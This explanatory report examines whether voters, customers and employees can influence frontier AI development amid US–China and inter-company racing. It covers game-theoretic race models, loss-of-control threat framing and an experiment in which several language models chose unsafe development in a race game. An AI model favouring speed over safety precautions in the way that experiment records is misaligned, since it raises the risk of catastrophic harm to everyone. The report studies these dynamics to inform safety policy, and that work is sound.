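# Can ordinary people influence AI development when states and companies are competing?

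## What it means for ordinary people to influence AI development

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. In China they include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Executives at some of these companies think AI could one day escape human control but keep building it, partly because they expect that others would build it anyway. This raises the question of whether anyone outside the competing companies and governments can change the speed or direction of AI development. "Ordinary people" is a loose term for those outsiders, including voters, customers and people who live near a data center. It also covers the many employees of AI companies who do not decide what their employer builds.

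### Who decides

Company leaders make the most immediate decisions, including when to start training a model, how long to test it, and whether to release it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

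Investors determine how much the companies can spend. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than twenty times China's disclosed private investment, according to Stanford's AI Index, as summarized in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). State-backed funds probably make China's total larger than it looks. Anthropic has also had stock-market shareholders since its public offering in November 2026.

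The money buys chips and electricity, and the suppliers of both have some influence. Nvidia sells the processors that developers most want. The US government restricts which of them China can buy, and it recently tightened its rules on how data centers rent computing power to Chinese firms. Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases for lack of advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Data centers account for roughly 40% of the growth in American electricity demand, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), and utilities and local officials can delay them. Governments can also speed up the work, as President Trump did with a 2025 order that expedited permits for data centers. But suppliers and governments mostly affect the pace of AI development,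 while a company's executives and researchers still largely choose what to build.

### How close the competitors are

The gap between competitors limits how long one of them can hold back before another takes the lead. Amodei puts the gap among American companies at "rarely more than a few months". Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI into one capability index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on that index from OpenAI on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back sixteen days later. The margins of error for the two models overlap, so their order is not quite certain.

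Estimates of the gap between the United States and China in AI vary widely, and much of the variation comes from the unit of measurement. Measured in time, the gap is fairly stable. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, in data through December 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware gave a range that now reaches nine months.

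The gap between the best American and Chinese AI models is small on some tests and much larger on others. The Stanford report called it "effectively closed" based on a 2.7% American lead in March 2026. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure compares scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on a single benchmark, LiveBench. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47 in late November, a difference of 28%.

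How far Chinese AI models appear to trail American ones depends heavily on the test, as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows. It ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and had dropped to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). But that same July, British and American government testers found it well behind at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Measuring the gap in months is more useful for judging who can wait, and most of the estimates in months fall between six and nine. Whether the gap is growing is less clear. CAISI thinks it is, while The Decoder's *China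 is falling behind in the AI race* reported in the spring that the gap was holding steady on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Control by one person and by many

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. The second covers a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. Altman and Brockman seem to have this case in mind when they write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender "humanity's control over its own future".

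Someone has individual control over an outcome if one act of theirs can change it, or noticeably change its probability. People have collective control if they could change the outcome by acting together, even if none of them could alone. People often have collective control without individual control. For example, a supermarket's shoppers could close it within weeks if they all stayed at home, though no single shopper could.

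The head of a company who says "if we stop, others will not" claims to be in the shopper's position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if all had held back. Researchers use formal models of racing to study when this description fits. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which is one source of the difficulty. Amodei (2026) gives another in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", and considers it undesirable because he also expects great benefits from AI and thinks developers can build it safely.

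If every developer who says this is right, no single developer can control the outcome, but people acting together may still be able to. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, concluded in the Axios report that developers have to coordinate a slowdown. Amodei asks for a milder measure he calls pacing, which means slowing gains in capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. He wants Congress to require it of American developers.

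The comparison with a shopper also somewhat understates the executives' influence. A supermarket has thousands of customers, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and each can see roughly what the others are doing. The others would notice a six-week delay at one company and might delay too. Amodei writes that how dangerous AI turns out to be depends a great deal on what its developers decide to do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any one company's choices make no difference.

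### Three links between a person and an outcome

For someone outside the companies, influence has to pass through three links. The person has to change what a group does, the group has to change what a company or government does, and that change has to affect the outcome after rivals have responded. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three steps, each on the assumption that the steps before it have succeeded, then the probability that the person changes the outcome is

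P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

Suppose a town is voting on whether to permit a large data center. Ten thousand residents vote independently, each equally likely to vote yes or no, and one more is deciding whether to vote. Her vote decides the result only if the others tie. For a large, even number of voters N, the chance of a tie is about √(2/(πN)), which is 0.8% for 10,000 voters. If, purely for illustration, a "no" result has a 50% chance of making the developer scale back its plans, and scaling back has a 10% chance of slowing AI development after rivals react, then her chance of slowing it is 0.008 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.04%. If the residents all vote no together, that result is certain, so their combined chance is 5%.

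If each resident instead has a 77% chance of voting no, the probability of a tie has about 750 zeros after the decimal point, so each resident has almost no individual control. The town still decides, and its chance of slowing AI is still 5%. But if rivals would fully make up for the lost data center, p₃ is zero, and neither the town nor any one resident can affect the pace of AI, however the vote goes. Only a larger group that also reached the rivals could then have control.

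The figure of 0.8% is generous because it assumes we know that each voter is equally likely to vote either way. In practice, nobody knows the balance of opinion that precisely. If the expected share of "no" votes is equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the chance of a tie among 10,000 voters drops to about 1 in 1,000. *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) sets out a more general result, proved by the philosopher Toby Ord. He assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak, and uses two inputs, the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning. Under that assumption, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much lower than 1 in the number of voters, unless the outcome is almost certain beforehand.

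A single vote is very unlikely to decide a national election. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. It multiplies the probability that the voter's state would be necessary for an electoral college win by the probability that the state would be tied if so. The average was 1 in 60 million, but the chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. For the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) estimated 1 in a million in the closest states and practically zero in Maryland or Oklahoma.

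Voting can still be worthwhile when one vote is very unlikely to decide the result. As the electorate grows, the chance of deciding the result falls, but the number of people who benefit from a better result rises at about the same rate. By Ord's reckoning, voting is therefore worthwhile roughly when the average citizen would gain more from the better candidate than the voter loses by voting. The same reasoning applies to other small contributions to a large outcome, as long as each later step towards that outcome has some chance of happening. Signing a public letter may do more than casting a secret ballot, because other people see the signature and may add their own.

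### Leverage and substitution

At the second link, companies and governments respond to leverage, which a group has when it can withhold something they need. Among the things AI companies need are skilled researchers, who are scarce and can leave or decline to join. Amodei describes a mild form of this leverage. When new recruits come to Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that "almost without fail" those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this claim, but the mechanism is plausible and needs only a few candidates.

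Votes influence companies indirectly, through officials who want to be re-elected. By GZERO Media's count, the AI industry had put about $150 million into the 2026 midterm elections before they took place, which suggests its leaders thought voters could hurt them. Permits give a town or state power over the land and electricity that a data center needs. Lawsuits can bind a company that ignores public opinion, but only where the law gives someone a claim, and courts are slow compared with a six-month lead over a competitor. Customers can reduce a company's revenue by refusing to buy from it. Reputation matters mostly through its effect on these other pressures, because a company with a bad name finds it harder to hire, sell and get permits.

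Successfully restraining one actor may achieve little if a rival takes up the work that actor gives up. This is called substitution. It is the usual reason for a low p₃, and China is the usual example. Amodei argued in his first essay on pacing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead. The AI policy researcher Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian objects that a rival needs the means to substitute as well as the wish to do so. China has plenty of electricity but lacks advanced chips and memory, and an American slowdown would not supply them. The delays at Zhipu AI fit this view. Qian's objection applies less to substitution between American companies, which have much better access to the same chips.

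By choosing what to use and buy, people surely shape the price and features of AI products. The coding company Cursor, for instance, built its own model on a cheap Chinese one, according to The Decoder. A more optimistic view is that these choices already steer AI development. Altman and Brockman write that commercial competition "gives people choice", and Amodei thinks customers can push companies toward responsible practices much as job candidates do. But a subscription is a poor way to express a view about how fast the whole field should move. The buyer gets a better chatbot, while any added risk falls on everyone, and switching from one frontier developer to another still funds a company in the race. SiliconANGLE reported Altman as saying that social choices should steer AI, rather than what some companies want.

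### How much control people say they have

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of Americans said they had little or no control over how AI is used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control, according to *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*. A 2026 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, which draws on its author's opinion research, compares the public's position with that of Formula 1 drivers, some of whom complain that AI now helps determine when their engines deploy power.

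The Pew question was about AI in daily life, not AI development. Someone can switch off every assistant on their phone and feel in control without affecting what any company trains next. Pew Research Center (2026) later came closer to the subject of development when it surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Nearly two-thirds said AI was advancing too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). About half used chatbots, so at least some of the people who think AI is moving too fast must be among its users. The public would have to work through government or companies to slow AI down, but 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly.

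## Models and experiments on racing: when a competitor can slow down

In a race, each developer or state gains by arriving first, which tempts it to cut precautions. Philosophers and economists have built simple mathematical models of such races to work out how much precaution a competitor can take without falling too far behind. The models mostly concern the third link between a person and an outcome, because they describe what rivals do when one competitor holds back.

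### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that much later work builds on, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

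Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth just under s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

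The leader can stay ahead with a safety level of up to Δ/e, or with complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At e = 0.3, the leader can take every precaution. The leader wins in all of these cases and takes risks only to stop the follower from overtaking.

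Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over many possible leads by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting precautions. For two teams with enmity e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give a 42% chance of disaster if everyone's capability is public, 33% if each team knows only its own, and zero if no team knows any capability, including its own. More information makes this race more dangerous because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. At lower enmity, the risk can be higher when teams know only their own capability than when all capabilities are public, but it is always lowest when no team knows any.

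"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described total ignorance as close to the truth, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. That is much less true now that public tests rank new models soon after release.

More teams usually make the race worse. With five teams instead of two, the same three figures become 67%, 67% and 60%. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

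There is no good way to put the real gap between American and Chinese developers into this formula, because the model measures a lead against the time a team would save by dropping all its precautions, and nobody knows how long that is. A seven-month lead would be enormous if dropping them saved only a few weeks, but would allow little safety if it saved two years. The teams in the model also choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other afterwards, as real companies can.

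### Companies that can watch each other and pause

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the level of AI that safety research and institutions are ready for, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, both face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. The hazard never falls, and usually rises, as the more capable company gets further above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, a company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

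The two economists then compare racing forever with a strategy of pacing. Under pacing, two companies that are level with each other behave as follows:

- Below the threshold, they race, since doing so carries no risk.
- On the threshold, they advance together at speed g.
- Somewhat above it, they both pause until safety catches up.
- Far above it, they race, because a pause would be so long that they would lose a lot of growth and remain in danger for much of it anyway.

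If one company is ahead, the follower races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait for it.

Whether pacing can last depends on how the hazard compares with the profit from speed. Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − g of capability per unit of time. If both companies race, their profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β), because each company's progress partly cancels the other's. If the hazard is below that figure, both companies are better off racing and pacing breaks down. The hazard here is an average over the whole race, weighted by how much it reduces the value of racing. A company whose rival always races gives up more profit growth by slowing down, (1 − g)α. If the hazard is above that amount, the company is still better off slowing down for a while, so endless racing is not stable.

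When the hazard is between the two limits, racing and pacing are both stable. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, where the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. Both companies would prefer that everyone pace. If the leader expects its rival never to slow down, it races, because racing at once gives it a payoff of 0.3448, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would get by waiting. If it expected the rival to start pacing after catching up, it would wait.

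Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this model because the companies give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Pacing is also easier when the companies are patient, because the worst hazards come later in the race. The companies don't need to care about anyone else to slow down. They do it to protect their own future profits, and a company that thinks the danger is small won't have that reason.

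Developers also use some models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn of their progress late. In an extension of the model, each company sees the other's capability only after a lag L. A company that stops pacing can then race unseen for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). If safety advances at half of full speed, six hidden months produce a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Pacing fails at any lag when hazard is low. In the middle range of hazard it survives only if the lag is short enough, and at high hazard it can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, could shorten the lag by working inside the companies.

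### How strong the incentive to race is

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to estimate the size of the incentive in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models three companies during a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Reaching the end of the period earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have at stake.

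Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard before a company accepts the delay. For three companies under a common rule that sets one research share for all, the answer is r, the monthly rate at which they discount the future, or 0.25%. A company in a race requires a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5%,

which is about 33 times as much. N is the number of companies, and π is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain, set at one half. The sensitivity κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. At the value used, 0.075 a month, a head start of one year multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Of the 0.75%, ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25%. The other 0.5% arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The contest for the prize supplies the 7.5%.

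In the main scenario, the racing companies finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between these two risks, but removing it after the companies have begun to count all the danger they create closes only 39%. The order matters because the effects of the contest and of the uncounted danger multiply each other. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share of the gap is 65%. In a milder scenario that starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, its average share falls to 44%.

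These figures are much less reliable than they look. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and chooses κ to produce that result. The contest is large in the model because it has to account for whatever part of that spending impatience and the uncounted danger don't explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the 50% share.

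The model's comparisons between scenarios are more useful than its absolute risk estimates. If one company alone cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, the other two also cut theirs, from 50% to 35% of computing power, rather than taking up the work. With one competitor nearly out of contention, they gain less from speed. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, but this reduction is only about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three companies.

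The number of companies also matters in the model. Two racing companies use 11% of their computing power for capability research and face a 53% risk, while four use 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk.

In Gan's model, requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the risk only to 54%, because the companies respond by racing harder. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but does not limit speed, would not slow the race.

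### Two kinds of game, and the case for a moratorium

In a prisoner's dilemma, each competitor does best to race whatever the other does. A race can also be an assurance game, in which each does best to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. A competitor who stops racing in an assurance game therefore wants assurance that the other will stop too.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how a contest between states can change from one game into the other. They respond to critics of a moratorium on superintelligence who say that racing on is in each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. The winner's AI has a 15% chance of escaping control if that state raced, and no chance if it paused. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the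 AI escapes control, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1 because extinction may be much worse than victory is good.

The table shows one state's payoffs, calculated from the paper's formulas. In this example, the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

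| The state's choice | C = 1, rival pauses | C = 1, rival races | C = 4, rival pauses | C = 4, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.18 |

When losing control is only as bad as winning is good (C = 1), the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but they get only 0.28 each if both race, compared with 0.50 each if both pause. Above about C = 1.6, a state does better by pausing if its rival pauses, so this holds when losing control is four times as bad (C = 4). Above about C = 8.9, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races.

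In the assurance game, a state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At C = 4, pausing is the better choice if the state thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will pause; at C = 2, the threshold is 79%. If both states think a pause is less likely than that, both race, which confirms their expectations. Believing that a race is inevitable therefore helps cause it, and an official who publicly declares that the other side will never stop makes that side less willing to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice however much the states trust each other. The middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model works like the assurance game, since a company there waits only if it expects its rival to pace.

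The argument is weaker when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing against a paused rival. Once C passes about 1.4, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. But the follower keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two values "Subversion", and the follower's behavior there resembles what American opponents of a pause fear from China.

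Several assumptions make the moratorium look better than it might be in practice. In the model, a pause removes the danger completely, and one of the states still gets a safe superintelligence and its benefits. Each state chooses only once, knows how bad a loss of control would be, and acts like a single rational person. The model also leaves out verification, though a state has less reason to trust a rival if it cannot check whether the rival has paused.

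The paper argues that governments increasingly see the danger as large, but its evidence is fairly thin. It cites polls, open letters, the founding of government AI safety institutes, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Still, it shows that racing is not automatically in a state's interest. Anyone who says it is must also believe that a loss of control would be fairly mild, or unlikely, compared with the gains from winning.

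### People and language models in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played a racing game for money. The analysis covers 338 participants. Each took the role of a company and played against one other person, choosing Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 point that round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

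The player who got furthest won a prize of 100 points, and tied players split it. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each in a race of average length. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. So pairs in the 10% group lost nothing on average by always choosing Unsafe, and only the other two groups faced a real conflict between speed and safety.

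The results did not support either of the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. For a player who was level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

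The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers excluded each player's first move. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe rose with the size of the lead. The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to take risks. Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, so a player certain to lose earned more by always choosing Unsafe and risked nothing. Real companies that fall behind may have similar incentives, but in a real catastrophe the loser would suffer too.

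Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with language models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, humans had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 22% of the time, GPT-5-nano 17%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. The models also differed in how they responded to being behind. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When tested, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled 97% of the rules but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. The models' choices are weak evidence of how companies or people behave.

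Even the human results are a limited guide to how real developers behave. The participants played for a few minutes against a stranger and risked only their own earnings. They had no investors, no reputation to protect, and no chance to negotiate. The experiment also did not vary the level of competition, so it cannot show how much competition increased Unsafe play.

The mathematical models treat a company or a state as one decision-maker. They leave out employees, boards and voters, so they cannot show whether a person can influence a group or a group can influence a company. They also cannot be used to tell which kind of race is under way, because that depends on the size of the hazard, the size of the lead and how much harm losing control would cause. Nobody has measured these, and executives disagree about them. The slowdowns of 2026 are better evidence than the models of how real rivals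 respond.

### What people outside the companies could change

Some quantities in the models depend on technology, such as how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions. Laws, customers and public pressure could change others.

Liability raises the cost of a disaster to the company that causes it by making the company pay for harm to others. In Gan's main scenario, companies that took into account all the danger their research creates for one another would cut that research from 50% to 3% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if companies bear some of society's losses. Legislators can write liability rules, and people who are harmed can sue under them. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Liability would therefore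 have to work through smaller accidents, or through insurance that companies must buy in advance.

Transparency has opposite effects in two of the models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who knows that a rival is close takes fewer precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival's progress makes it safer to slow down. The results differ because teams in the older model choose only once, so information about a rival can lead them to cut precautions but can't help them respond if the rival stops holding back. The newer model seems closer to how developers behave, since they can change their plans from month to month. This is a reason for companies to disclose promptly what they are building internally. Legislators could require such disclosure, and employees could support it by reporting what they see.

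Transparency would be more radical if every company published its capability research immediately. In Gan's model, this slows companies to the pace of the common rule because none of them can get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

Reducing hostility between rivals would also help, as the fall from 70% to 40% in the two-team example shows. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, lowering the winner's advantage, W, has a similar effect. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 for two evenly matched states, a mutual pause becomes stable once losing control is 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, instead of 1.6 times. States could lower W by promising to share the benefits of AI, and citizens could press them to do so. But not all hostility comes from misunderstanding. Friendlier talks alone would not much lower e for someone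 who thinks an authoritarian victory would be a disaster.

The size of the prize may be the easiest of these quantities for customers and governments to influence. When Gan halves the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain, research falls from 50% to 8% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Halving the advantage of arriving early has almost the same effect. Customers who can easily switch to a later product reduce that advantage, as do governments that divide their contracts among several suppliers. But a smaller prize makes restraint by a single company less effective. If there are three companies and the prize is less than three times what each would keep anyway, the other two speed up slightly when one slows down a little.

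## Refusing military work: Google staff in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

People inside AI companies often disagree about what to build, and military contracts have caused some of the sharpest disputes. In 2018, Google's employees persuaded the company to give up a US Department of Defense project. In 2026, Anthropic refused to allow two military uses of its Claude models, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal business.

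### Google and Project Maven

The Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Its drones recorded far more footage than analysts could watch, and the department wanted software to pick out vehicles, people and other objects. Google's cloud division joined that September as a subcontractor and supplied image-recognition tools.

Few employees knew about the contract until late February 2018, when someone shared details on an internal mailing list. Gizmodo made it public on March 6. Google's managers called the work non-offensive because the software only flagged images for people to review. Employees who objected thought the military could easily use the software to help choose targets. They wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About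 3,100 people had signed by April 4, when the New York Times published the letter. The total later reached about 4,000, nearly 5% of the 85,000 people then working for Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen employees resigned in protest.

On June 1, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Six days later, Pichai published a set of principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. He added that Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

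The employees had leverage because Google needed them much more than it needed the contract. Greene told staff the contract was worth $9 million, while Alphabet's revenue in 2017 was about $111 billion. Leaked emails later showed that managers hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, but even that was only about 0.2% of revenue. People who could do advanced machine learning were scarce. Element AI, a Canadian company, estimated in early 2018 that about 22,000 people worldwide had doctoral-level training in the field. Google's competitors would gladly have hired any employees with these skills who left.

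A much smaller group used the same kind of leverage more directly. That June, Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in the cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature Google needed to win sensitive government contracts. Their managers postponed it. Nine people could delay the feature because Google had few others who could build it.

### Where the work went

Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over work on it in 2019 and built the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to combine intelligence and identify targets. In May 2025, the Defense Department raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion.

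Google also returned to military work. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. On February 4, 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with them to support national security. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, and because it had no legal force, Google could drop it without anyone's permission.

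The department gave Google an AI agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That December, it chose Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform for its military and civilian staff. In April 2026, hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Within days, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the department use its models on classified systems for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly discourages mass surveillance of Americans and the use of autonomous weapons without human oversight, but does not let Google veto lawful military decisions.

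The first two of the three links held in 2018. A few organizers won over thousands of colleagues, and those colleagues changed the company's decision within three months of the contract becoming public. The third link mostly failed, because the department got its software from Palantir instead. The protest may have delayed Project Maven, but nobody has measured by how much. The protest's clearest effect was to keep Google out of weapons work for several years while its rivals took up that work.

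### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute that followed and sets out the facts that neither side contested. Anthropic's policy for military users permitted foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see how the Defense Department was using Claude or block a forbidden use. While they were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, its own agreement worth up to $200 million.

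In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began negotiating over Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The department insisted that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, Anthropic was concerned that AI makes possible new kinds of monitoring that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out.

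On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that these threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

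Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department of Defense and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his order would have applied to Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

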